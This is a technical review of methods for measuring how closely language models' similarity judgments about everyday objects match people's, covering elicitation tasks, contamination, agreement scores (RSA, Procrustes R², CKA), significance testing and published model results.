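The researchers then gave the same tasks to OpenAI's GPT-3. It listed the features of each item five times, which produced 580 different features, some of them wrong (anvils "have wings"). It then answered a yes-or-no question about all 17,400 combinations of item and feature, such as whether alligators are ectothermic. This step raised the number of combinations marked as true from 786 to 7,845. The table shows the share of the variation in each human structure that GPT-3's structures explained.

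| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triplets | Human pair ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3 seems to organise tools and reptiles very differently from people when measured only by pair ratings, but when measured only by verified features, it matches people about as well as one human task matches another.

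Most of the inconsistency came from the pair ratings, which explained less than half of the variation in GPT-3's other two structures. GPT-3's verified features and triplets agreed at 72%, the same as the least consistent pair of human tasks. The paper concludes that the triplet structure did not align well with people, but this does not fit the 69% to 82% agreement in its results.

GPT-3's ratings may have done badly for reasons unrelated to its concepts. Ten people rated each pair, but the study reports no repeated ratings from GPT-3. The test was also easy in one respect, because 225 of the 435 pairs contain one reptile or amphibian and one tool, so a structure can score well largely by separating the two groups. Suresh and colleagues also had some models reason step by step before answering, which brought the models closer to people but made only some of them more consistent across tasks.

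Nobody seems to have repeated all three tasks on newer models. Later work such as *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the 2023 study for the claim that models' structure varies with the task. Newer models do seem to be better at rating pairs, the task that GPT-3 did worst. On the 67 words, Ogg and Wolmetz found that GPT-3.5's pair ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.46 and GPT-4's at 0.70. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that models which grade other models' answers can be inconsistent between scoring one answer and comparing two, although those are judgments of quality, not similarity. Today's best models may well be more consistent than GPT-3, but researchers who use only one task can't assume that they are.

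### Do the two routes agree?

Schiekiera and colleagues compared prompted answers with internal activations in eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the forced-choice task, a model was given a noun and picked the two most related nouns from a list of 16 others. Each noun had 313 trials, which together covered each of the other 4,999 nouns once. In free association, the model produced five words in response to a noun, 126 times for each noun. The researchers treated two nouns as similar if they drew similar responses, and correlated these similarities with those from the activations.

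Averaged over models, layers and contexts, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. They argue that free association did worse because its answers are spread over an open vocabulary, so two nouns rarely share many of them. The average structure of the other seven models' activations correlated with the target model's at 0.74. Other models' activations therefore predicted a model's internal structure better than its own forced-choice answers did, even though those answers came from about 1.6 million trials. Still, the forced-choice answers contained some information specific to the model, since adding them to the other predictors explained about two percentage points more of the variation among new words.

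Both routes can be valid despite a correlation of 0.43, because an answer depends on the activations and also on how the model uses them to respond to a particular question. For a driving system that has to act on the word "pedestrian", the prompted structure is arguably more relevant, because it is closer to what the system will do.

Linhardt and colleagues compared 32 models with people using both routes. They used 2,539 word triplets with at least 17 human judgments each, and scored each model by the share of triplets on which it picked the same word as the majority of people. The average person scores 82%. OpenELM-450M also scored 82% through its activations, but its instruction-tuned version scored zero when prompted because it never answered in the required format. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 80% through its activations but 44% when prompted, even though only 4% of its answers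 were invalid. For the largest models, the two routes mostly gave similar scores. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 82% through its activations and 83% when prompted.

The researchers suggested from these results that a model's score through its activations might be a rough upper limit on its score when prompted. But in their tests, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 71% through its activations and 80% when prompted.

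The paper's title comes from a triplet on which people and models differ. Most people say "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat" than "rat" is, but the activations of every model without instruction tuning favour "rat". People also pair "dryer" with "lint", where the models pair it with "dishwasher", and "surfboard" with "pier", where the models pair it with "toothbrush". The researchers suggest that people may judge similarity by association, while similarity in the models' activations may reflect type. They call this only a possibility because it rests on a few examples that they picked from the triplets with the clearest disagreement. A comparison on THINGS could not have included the "cat" triplet, because the makers of THINGS excluded sounds.

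### A higher score without much new knowledge

Studdiford and colleagues ran their triplet task on several models before and after instruction tuning. A base model has learned only to continue text, and instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests. They scored each model by Procrustes R², the share of variation in the human embedding that the model's embedding explains.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
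|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.092 | 0.085 |

Qwen2.5-7B's score more than quadrupled. The model probably didn't learn most of its information about lions and banjos during instruction tuning, which uses far less text than the initial training and mainly shapes how a model responds. More likely, the base model often failed to respond to the prompt as a question, even though the researchers added "Answer:" at the end to help. A model that answers almost at random produces a nearly random embedding, regardless of what it has learned.

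The activations partly support this reading. Linhardt and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B already agreed with the human majority on 66% of triplets, compared with 50% for guessing, and the tuned version agreed on 79%. So tuning may have changed the internal structure as well. But they gave base models only the word and tuned models the word inside a chat message, which could account for some of the difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base version agreed on 81% of triplets and the tuned version on 82%.

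Scores can also fall during later training. OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 0.179 as a base model to 0.357 after two stages of tuning, then dropped to 0.241 after a third, which rewarded it for answers that a program could check. The third stage probably did not remove the model's knowledge of the concepts.

A low prompted score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concepts. A simple control is to include triplets with obvious answers, such as whether ravioli is more like tortellini or a tank. If the model fails those too, the researcher should suspect the prompt first.

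### Whether the model has seen the human answers

The THINGS judgments and the embedding fitted to them are public, so they may be in a model's training data. The model could then reproduce memorised human answers, a problem known as contamination. Learning from ordinary text that cats and dogs are both pets is not contamination, because the comparison is meant to detect that kind of knowledge.

No study appears to have measured how much contamination affects similarity scores, but models memorise other material from psychology. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, score the answers, and adjust their own answers to reach a target score.

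The risk that a model has memorised the human data probably depends on the data's form. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested Llama 3 70B partly on SimLex-999, a list of word pairs with an average human rating for each. A short public list like that is easy to memorise, while the millions of separate THINGS judgments, each about three photographs, are probably much harder.

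Rewording the questions is only a partial remedy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which examined six leading models on a popular knowledge test, concludes that paraphrasing deals with word-for-word memorisation. Detecting answers a model has absorbed from many scattered sources takes new test material. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends searching open training data for the human data and, if they turn up, switching to new words with new judgments. For commercial models, it suggests using human data that are very unlikely to have been in the training set.

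A similarity study can test for contamination by drawing new items by the same rule as the old ones, collecting new human judgments, and keeping them private until the test is over. If a model's score, relative to how well people agree with each other, is much lower on the new items than on the old ones, contamination is a likely explanation.

### Checks to run

The first check is to obtain the model's similarity structure from two tasks on the same items, such as triplets and pair ratings, and compare the two structures with each other before comparing either with people's. The match between human structures from different tasks gives a standard for how closely the model's two structures should match. In the study of tools and reptiles, the human match was 72% to 96%.

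Researchers should also try several prompts, including different wordings and both orders of the options. If they use ratings, they should have the model compare items with themselves. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) did this with documents. Under three prompts, identical documents scored 100 out of 100 more than 99% of the time. Under a fourth, which had the model first break each document into short statements, they averaged 58.

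The third is to repeat the whole procedure with the same prompt to measure the variation between runs. Repeats are cheap on small commercial models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that 19,500 judgments cost less than $7. At that rate, 35,000 triplet judgments under each of five prompts would cost about $60.

The fourth check, if the model's weights are available, is to measure its activations too, with the layer, context and distance measure fixed beforehand. If the prompted score is low but the activations match people well, the prompt is the more likely cause of the low score.

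Researchers should report all the resulting scores and state which version they had chosen in advance. If changing the prompt reverses the ranking of two models, the study has not shown that either is closer to people.

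## Computing the agreement between two similarity structures

Once people and a model have judged the same items, researchers usually summarise the agreement between the two similarity structures as a single score. The four common scores are representational similarity analysis (RSA), odd-one-out accuracy, Procrustes R² and centred kernel alignment (CKA). They penalise different errors, so two models can tie on one score and differ on another.

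Suppose we compare human and model distances among dog, cat, hammer and saw, and the model reverses the order of the two smallest but matches the human distances on the rest.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 2 |
| hammer–saw | 2 | 1 |
| cat–hammer | 7 | 7 |
| dog–hammer | 8 | 8 |
| dog–saw | 9 | 9 |
| cat–saw | 10 | 10 |

### Correlating ranks

RSA takes the distances above the diagonal of each matrix, ranks them from smallest to largest and correlates the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, Spearman's formula gives

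ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *g*²) / [*m* × (*m*² − 1)]

where *m* is the number of pairs and *g* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The model is off by one rank on two pairs, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35) = 0.94.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing ranks because researchers seldom have reason to expect a linear relationship between a model's distances and the measured ones. For example, people may put most of their ratings near the top of the scale, which distorts the distances but not their order.

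The drawback is that RSA scores a small error and a large one the same if they shift the ranks equally. A second model might instead swap hammer–saw with cat–hammer, so that hammer is 2 from cat and 7 from saw. These are also neighbouring ranks, so ρ is again 0.94, even though this model puts a hammer closer to a cat than to a saw. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the raw distances does distinguish the two models, giving 0.99 for the first and 0.65 for the second.

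Tied distances require a different formula, Kendall's tau-a. It compares every two distances, counts how often both systems put them in the same order, subtracts the number of times they put them in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of comparisons. The first model agrees with people on 14 of 15 comparisons, so its tau-a is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. A cruder model might have only two distance values, a short one within each category and a long one between animals and tools. Its Spearman correlation is still 0.83, but its tau-a is only 0.53 because tied comparisons count as zero.

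Nili and colleagues tested both formulas on simulated data with a known right answer. Spearman's correlation ranked two category-only models significantly above the true model, while tau-a ranked the true model first. Tau-a is often the better choice for ratings from 1 to 7, because they produce many ties. Matlab's built-in function computes a different version, tau-b, which penalizes ties less.

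### Counting matching choices

Odd-one-out accuracy is the fraction of triplets on which the model picks the same item as people. The four items form four triplets, and the first model matches people on all of them because a triplet only compares pairs that share an item. Dog–cat and hammer–saw share no item, so no triplet compares their distances.

The second model scores three out of four because, given cat, hammer and saw, it picks saw as the odd one out, while people pick cat. Odd-one-out accuracy therefore distinguishes two models that have the same RSA score, but it does not detect an error that RSA detects.

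In larger sets, triplets directly test only a small share of the comparisons that RSA tests. A set of 128 items gives about 33 million pairs of distances to compare, but only 3% of those pairs share an item, as a triplet requires. An embedding fitted to the triplet answers recovers some of the other comparisons indirectly. For example, if dog–cat is shorter than cat–hammer, and cat–hammer is shorter than hammer–saw, then dog–cat must be shorter than hammer–saw.

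An accuracy figure means little unless the study defines a correct answer. If the correct answer is the majority's choice, as in the study by Linhardt and colleagues, a perfect model would reach 100%. If the model is scored against each individual answer, a perfect model would reach only the noise ceiling, which is about 68% on THINGS.

### Lining up two embeddings

Procrustes R² compares embeddings. It shifts, rotates and scales the model's embedding to bring each item as close as possible to the same item in the human embedding, then measures what is left over. Studdiford and colleagues, who use it as their main score, define it as

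R² = 1 − (squared distances remaining between matching points) / (squared distances of the human points from their centre)

The best fit has an exact solution. Let *X* hold the human coordinates and *Y* the model's, with a row for each item, a column for each dimension, and every column centred on zero. Write ‖*X*‖² for the sum of the squared entries. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the solution for rotation alone, which leaves a squared error of

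‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2*K*

Here *K* is the sum of the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*, which measure how strongly the two embeddings vary together along each pair of best-matching directions. Multiplying the model's coordinates by *s* changes the error to ‖*X*‖² + *s*²‖*Y*‖² − 2*sK*, which is smallest when *s* = *K*/‖*Y*‖². Substituting that value gives

R² = *K*² / (‖*X*‖² × ‖*Y*‖²)

The formula is symmetric, so fitting the human embedding to the model's would give the same score.

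The four-item example first needs an embedding, but no arrangement of points has exactly these distances, because going from cat to hammer to saw covers 7 + 2 = 9, which is shorter than the direct distance of 10 from cat to saw. Human judgments don't have to satisfy geometric constraints, so an embedding is often only an approximation. Classical multidimensional scaling, a standard method, finds points in two dimensions that roughly fit each set of distances. The R² between the human points and the first model's points is 0.999, because swapping distances of 1 and 2 barely moves the points when the animals and tools are 7 to 10 apart.

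An R² above zero does not by itself show agreement. Two random embeddings of 128 items in 30 equally important dimensions would score about 0.16, because fitting a rotation in 30 dimensions means adjusting 435 angles, which always produces some match. The figure is lower if a few dimensions dominate. Shuffling the item labels, as described below, gives the right baseline for a particular study.

### Comparing tables of inner products

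CKA also starts from coordinates, but it needs no rotation. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics*, a study of how separately trained networks solve the same tasks, gives the formula for the usual linear version. In the same notation,

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

An equivalent method computes the inner product of every pair of items in each embedding, giving one item-by-item table per embedding. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) explains that CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables when each is written as a single list of numbers. CKA is therefore closely related to RSA. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) proves that, under simple assumptions about noise, linear CKA is identical to a version of RSA that accounts for correlated errors in the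 distances.

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared singular values, whereas the numerator of Procrustes R² is the square of their sum. CKA therefore gives more weight to the largest dimensions. Suppose 90% of the variation in both embeddings lies along a shared dimension separating animals from tools, and the remaining 10% is unrelated. CKA is then 0.99 and Procrustes R² is 0.81. In the four-item example, CKA rounds to 1.00.

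CKA is seriously biased when there are more dimensions than items, as there usually are with activations. If two models each assigned 4,096 random numbers to each of 128 words, their CKA would be about 0.97. With so many numbers per word, each word's inner product with itself is much larger than its inner products with other words, which makes any two tables of inner products look alike. An unbiased version of CKA corrects this. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a value near zero on that version means no more agreement than chance would produce.

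### What the scores ignore

The table shows which changes to a model's structure leave each score the same.

| Change | RSA | Odd-one-out accuracy | Procrustes R² | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the embedding | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Scaling everything uniformly | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rescaling distances but keeping their order | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Reweighting the dimensions | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

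The entries for RSA and odd-one-out accuracy assume Euclidean distances. Cosine distances would give the same entries, but Klabunde and colleagues point out that RSA's behaviour depends on the distance measure. For instance, if the distance is one minus the correlation between two items' coordinates, rotating the embedding can change the score. Some versions of Procrustes leave out the scaling step, so uniform scaling changes their scores.

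Ignoring rotation makes sense because the axes of most embeddings are arbitrary. Ignoring rescaling is useful if people and models use a rating scale differently, but it discards information if the sizes of the distances are trustworthy.

### Reweighting a model's dimensions

Reweighting a model's features can change all four scores, so a model can score badly because it gives the right distinctions the wrong weight. For example, a model might record only whether a word names an animal (0) or a tool (1) and how many letters the word has. Dog and saw differ by 1 in category and 0 in length, so their squared distance is 1. Hammer and saw differ by 0 in category and 3 in length, so their squared distance is 9. The model therefore picks hammer as the odd one out of dog, hammer and saw. It matches people on only two of the four triplets.

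A fitted score gives each dimension *f* a weight *w*(*f*) of zero or more before computing the distances:

*d*²(*i*, *j*) = sum over all dimensions of *w*(*f*) × [*x*(*i*, *f*) − *x*(*j*, *f*)]²

A computer finds the weights that best reproduce the human distances. In this example, it can set the weight on word length to zero, and the model then matches people on all four triplets. The model already separated animals from tools, but the difference in word length outweighed this separation.

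Fitting therefore helps to show whether a model lacks a distinction or only underweights it. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) simulated brain scans from one layer of an image-recognition network, then tried to identify that layer from the scans. Comparisons that ignored how a scanner blends the signals of neighbouring cells systematically picked the wrong layer, while models with fitted weights could recover the right one.

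A flexible enough fit can match anything. Linear regression, which can mix dimensions as well as reweight them, can perfectly reproduce any human embedding of 128 items from 127 columns of random numbers. A fitted score is therefore meaningful only on data not used in the fitting.

The test needs to hold out items as well as distances, because the distances used for fitting would otherwise contain information about the same items. For example, a researcher who holds out dog–saw but fits the weights to dog–hammer and cat–saw has already used both dog and saw. Schütt and colleagues split the items into groups, fit the weights to distances between items in some groups, and test them on distances within the group left out. They also hold out people, so that the weights can't adapt to the quirks of particular participants.

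Splitting 128 items into five groups leaves only 1,575 of the 8,128 distances for testing, because the rest are between items in different groups. Schütt and colleagues suggest five groups for 40 items or more and fewer groups for smaller sets, although they describe these numbers as ad hoc. The score also depends partly on which items are grouped together, so they recommend making two random splits for each bootstrap sample (a method described below). Two splits are enough to estimate how much uncertainty the splitting adds and subtract it.

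Fitted and unfitted scores measure different things. If a driving system separates jaywalkers from lamp posts only after a researcher reweights its dimensions, the system represents the distinction but may still fail to brake for a jaywalker.

### Testing a score against chance

To find out whether a score could be luck, researchers shuffle the item labels of one matrix and compute the score again. The rows and columns have to move together, so that the shuffled matrix still describes a possible set of items. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, a study of how the brain represents places people can walk through, repeats this 5,000 times and computes

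*p* = (number of shuffles that score at least as high + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

Four items have only 24 possible orders, so we can check them all. The first model's RSA score of 0.94 occurs only with the correct labels, which gives *p* = 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest value possible with four items. Nili and colleagues give seven items as the minimum for this test, and their software requires 20.

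Researchers shuffle items rather than individual distances because the distances are not independent. If a model misplaces "saw", its distances to "dog", "cat" and "hammer" are all likely to be wrong. With 128 items, one misplaced item affects 127 distances. An ordinary significance test would treat all 8,128 distances as separate pieces of evidence, so even a correlation of 0.03 would be statistically significant.

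The shuffle test is easy to pass. Schütt and colleagues note that even very different systems tend to correlate positively, because almost all of them place physically very similar items close together. They warn against treating a significant score as support for a particular model. The test also can't show that one model is better than another, because its null hypothesis is that the model's structure is unrelated to people's, not that two models are equally good.

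### Resampling items and people

Comparing two models requires an estimate of how much their scores would change with new items and new people. The usual method is the bootstrap. The researcher draws 128 items at random from the original 128, allowing repeats, computes both models' scores on that sample, and does this thousands of times. If the difference between the models changes sign often, the data do not show which model is closer to people.

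An item drawn twice has a distance of zero to its own copy in both matrices, which inflates the agreement. Schütt and colleagues leave those entries out. The study of visual scenes avoids repeats by drawing 90% of the items without replacement each time. But these samples overlap so much that their spread understates the true uncertainty and needs scaling up. For a simple average, the spread is only about a third of the true uncertainty.

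Resampling people but not items can make equally good models appear to differ. Schütt and colleagues simulated pairs of models that were equally good across 1,000 items, then compared them on a smaller random selection. A valid test should have a false positive rate of no more than 5%. For tests that allowed only for differences between people, the rate rose with the number of people, reaching 60% with 40 people. Adding people makes the scores on the selected items more precise, but it doesn't reduce the error from the random choice of items.

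Resampling both at once has the opposite fault, because it counts measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three bootstraps:

corrected variance = 2 × (variance from people + variance from items) − variance from both

Suppose the true contributions are 1 from people, 4 from items and 2 from noise, for a total of 7. Resampling only people gives 1 + 2 = 3, resampling only items gives 4 + 2 = 6, and resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The formula returns 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. In simulations, the estimates were accurate with at least 20 people and 40 items.

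Resampling people is awkward with THINGS because each person answered only a tiny share of the triplets, so there are no individual matrices to resample. A researcher would have to resample people, pool their answers and fit a new embedding each time. Resampling items takes much less computation and probably matters more when thousands of people have contributed. But the bootstrap treats the items as a random sample, and a hand-balanced set such as the 128 objects isn't one.

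### Scoring against the noise ceiling

A score also needs a noise ceiling for the same quantity. For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate this ceiling as a range. The upper end comes from correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone's, and it is slightly too high because that average includes the person's own matrix. The lower end comes from correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. If a model scores below the range, a better model could score higher. If it reaches the range but the ceiling is low, finding its remaining errors requires better data.

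Some researchers divide the score by the ceiling, while others show the two side by side. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* plots the ceiling on its graphs and leaves the scores uncorrected. Showing both is usually safer, because division hides uncertainty about the ceiling. A score of 0.30 is 50% of a ceiling of 0.60, but if the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70, the share could be from 43% to 60%.

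If a researcher divides a model's accuracy by the ceiling, they first have to subtract chance accuracy from both. With chance at 33.3% and a ceiling of 68%, a model that gets 55% of odd-one-out answers right has gone (55 − 33.3)/(68 − 33.3), or about 62%, of the way from chance to the ceiling. Dividing 55 by 68 would overstate this as 81%.

### How far the scores agree in practice

Studdiford and colleagues computed three of the scores for their language models and correlated them across the models that had public benchmark results. Procrustes R² and CKA correlated at 0.99, CKA and RSA at 0.98, and Procrustes R² and RSA at 0.97. The choice of score therefore hardly affects their broad conclusions, such as the benefit of instruction tuning.

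The models' R² values range from 0.025 to 0.492, so almost any sensible score would separate the best from the worst. But a different score could easily reorder the eight best models, which all lie within 0.05 of one another. Even when two scores correlate at 0.97, the part of one that the other can't predict has about a quarter of that score's overall spread, or roughly 0.03 on the R² scale.

The measures agree less closely in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), which compared scores across regions of the human brain. RSA with ranks and RSA with raw distances correlated at 0.99, but CKA and RSA with raw distances correlated at only 0.91. CKA gave lower scores to early visual areas and a higher score to an area further along the visual pathway than RSA did, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant dimensions.

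Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested 24 similarity measures on pairs of neural networks whose true similarity they could partly control. One test checked whether a measure rated layers close together in a network as more similar than layers far apart. For ResNet18, an image-recognition network, the correlation between similarity and closeness was 0.97 for RSA, 0.87 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes. No measure was best in every case. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for models of graphs.

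Small technical choices also mattered. In another test, measures had to distinguish language models trained on correct labels from ones trained on partly or wholly random labels. Procrustes scored 0.86 on one set of models, but only 0.49 when the researchers first scaled every representation to the same size. These tests show that scores that agree in one study may not agree in the next, but they only compare networks with each other, so they don't show which score best captures human similarity.

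There is a theoretical argument that the choice of measure should eventually stop mattering. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that if two minimal networks, meaning ones with no spare parts, solve a sufficiently hard task and match under a loose comparison, they must also match under a much stricter one. But today's language models are far from minimal, and people's similarity judgments are not the output of a network trained on the same task. The loose comparison in the proof also allows any linear mapping between the networks, including one that reweights dimensions, so a match under it does not guarantee a high CKA.

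### Which score to use

Odd-one-out accuracy is a good measure of whether a model would make the same choices as people. It can be computed directly from prompted answers, without an embedding, and has a clear guessing rate and ceiling. But it compares only pairs that share an item, so RSA is better for checking the whole order of the distances, including whether dog and cat are closer than hammer and saw. RSA also works well when people and models used different rating scales. If there are many ties, tau-a is a better choice than Spearman's correlation.

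Procrustes R² is most useful for finding where a model goes wrong, because the fit leaves a separate error for each item. If the model places "hammer" among the animals, the error for "hammer" will stand out even when the overall score is high. CKA is convenient for comparing activations, which may have thousands of dimensions and a different number in each system, but only in its unbiased version.

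A fitted score is the right one for testing whether a model encodes a distinction at all. Reporting it beside an unfitted score on the same held-out items shows how much of the model's disagreement with people comes from weighting. If reweighting removes most of the disagreement, the model mostly has the right distinctions but weights them differently than people do. If the disagreement remains, the distinctions may be missing, or the model may encode them in a form that reweighting can't recover.

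## How closely language models agree with people

Language models agree with people about everyday objects far more often than they would by guessing, but less often than a perfect model could. The size of the gap depends on the model, the task and the score, and most published figures are for models that their makers have since replaced.

### Predicting people's odd-one-out choices

The clearest test against a human ceiling is in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, which used Llama 3 70B, an open model Meta released in 2024. The researchers showed the model a series of definitions, each followed by the word it defines, and then the definition of a THINGS object. They recorded the model's activations just before it would name the object, and used the similarities between these activations to predict which of three objects people had picked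 as the odd one out.

With 48 or more worked examples in the prompt, the predictions matched about 52% of people's answers. That is a little over halfway between guessing, which would match 33%, and the noise ceiling of about 68%. For comparison, the researchers made the same predictions from fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, and from sense vectors, which give each meaning of a word its own vector.

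| Source of the similarities | Odd-one-out accuracy | Share of the way from guessing to the ceiling | Correlation with SimLex-999 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 43.5% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Sense vectors | 49.7% | 48% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.4% | 56% | 0.78 |

Sense vectors close about 70% of the gap between fastText and Llama on THINGS, so ambiguous words such as "bat" may account for much of that gap. Llama's lead is larger on SimLex-999, where people rate how similar two words are and disregard association. The words "coffee" and "cup" have similar fastText vectors because they often appear together, but coffee and cups are not similar things. Llama may also have memorised some of the SimLex-999 ratings.

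The THINGS comparison puts Llama at a slight disadvantage, because people saw photographs and the model was given definitions. Llama did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture, which definitions often leave out.

The same activations also predicted human ratings of single properties, such as how fast animals are. Across 52 combinations of category and property, the median correlation between the predictions and people's ratings was 0.82, and the reliability of the ratings was 0.95. The model therefore encodes a good deal about these objects that a single similarity score would not capture.

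### Asking the models 4.7 million questions

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) asked the models the odd-one-out questions directly. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 photographs, and collected each model's answers to the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. Both models were released by the end of 2023, and their makers had replaced them by the time *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2025.

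The researchers used SPoSE, the same method used for the human data, to fit an embedding to each model's answers. They then checked how well each embedding predicted answers they had held back.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back answers from the same source | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for that source | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
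| Share of the way from guessing to the ceiling | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Objects that the embedding places in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

These accuracies do not measure agreement with people. An embedding of ChatGPT's choices predicts ChatGPT's other choices with 56.7% accuracy, which shows that the model answers in a fairly regular way. A model whose choices were regular but very unlike people's could score just as well. The paper also reports that the embeddings reach 87%, 86% and 95% of the best possible accuracy, but those percentages include credit for guessing, which the third row of the table subtracts.

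The category result is more informative about content. The researchers took 1,112 objects from 18 categories and assigned each one to the category whose average position was nearest. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Nobody had told the models to sort by category, but tools still ended up near other tools, and furniture near other furniture.

Most of the dimensions were also easy to name. Ten of the researchers looked at the objects that scored highest on each dimension and proposed labels, such as "animal-related" or "hot drink-related". They judged 60 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 57 of Gemini's easy to interpret, compared with 62 of the human ones. As a control, they ran the same procedure on random vectors, and none of the resulting dimensions made sense, so the fitting method does not produce meaningful dimensions by itself. Each model has 66 dimensions because the researchers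 kept its 66 most reproducible ones to match the human embedding.

The evidence that these dimensions match human ones is weaker. For ChatGPT, 31 of the 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with some human dimension, and for Gemini 42 did. Correlations that high are very unlikely to arise by chance with 1,854 objects, but two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. The models also grouped objects differently from people. ChatGPT had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for vegetables and fruit, while people's choices reflected broader groups. People also drew on more properties at once. Predicting their choices nearly as well as the full embedding did took 7 to 13 dimensions per object, while predicting ChatGPT's took only 3 to 8.

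To measure agreement with people directly, Du and colleagues collected answers to every triplet of 48 objects and correlated the resulting similarities. They show these correlations only in a chart, but report that language models, with or without image input, agreed with people more closely than the other kinds of model they tested, such as networks trained only on images. In a small test, GPT-4 agreed with people more closely than ChatGPT-3.5 did, but a clear gap remained.

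Some of the gap may come from which features the models focus on. In one triplet, people chose based on the colour red, while ChatGPT chose based on whether the objects were protective. When the researchers added an instruction to focus on "red" or "color", ChatGPT made the same choice as people. It could evidently use the objects' colour, but did not do so unprompted. This is a single example that the researchers chose as an illustration.

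The researchers also compared the embeddings with brain scans of people looking at photographs of scenes. With RSA, ChatGPT's embedding matched the scans about 60% as well as the human one did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When they fitted weights to the dimensions, ChatGPT's figure rose to 90% and Gemini's embedding did nearly as well as the human one. But nobody had collected triplet answers about those scenes, so the researchers estimated all three embeddings from the output of one image model, CLIP. This probably made the embeddings more alike.

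### Which models score highest

Studdiford and colleagues tested far more models, 77 in all. The models had between 100 million and 42 billion parameters and dated from 2020 (T5) to 2025 (Gemma 3 and Qwen3). On the 128 objects, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B had the highest Procrustes R², at 0.492, and GPT-J-6B, a base model from 2021, had the lowest, at 0.025.

Even the best open model therefore left about half of the variation in the human embedding unexplained. It is unclear how much of that half any model could explain, because the researchers used a strong commercial model as an approximate upper bound instead of a noise ceiling. In the study of tools and reptiles by Suresh and colleagues, human structures from different tasks shared 72% to 96% of their variation. If human structures for the 128 objects are even roughly as consistent, the ceiling is well above 0.49.

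Instruction tuning predicted a model's score better than any other factor. With other factors held constant, tuned models had an R² about 0.13 higher. Some of that difference probably reflects tuned models being better at answering prompts, as the comparison of base and tuned versions suggested. Tuned models had the same advantage on the study's 213 emotion words.

Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.45 between parameter count and R². But size had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for instruction tuning, layer width and context length. Phi-3.5-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 0.457, almost the same as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Newer models did not always score higher. Qwen3-14B scored 0.337, below its predecessor's 0.492.

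Considered alone, training on images made no difference to the models' scores, and in the combined analysis it was associated with lower scores. The models here read only the objects' names, while Gemini saw photographs during the test, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. The sample included few models trained on images, and the researchers warn against firm conclusions about them.

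The ranking gives a score of only 0.087 to gpt-oss-20b, the name of an open reasoning model from OpenAI, but that score may belong to a different model. The paper's appendix cites the 2022 paper on GPT-NeoX-20B for this entry and describes a model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which fits that much older base model. The entry needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Agreement and benchmark scores

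If a similarity score reflects how well a model understands things, better models should have higher scores. Studdiford and colleagues checked this against six standard benchmarks, using the models with public results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with Procrustes R² |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied difficult tasks | 0.74 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.71 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.68 |
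| MATH | Mathematics problems | 0.61 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.56 |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 0.36 |

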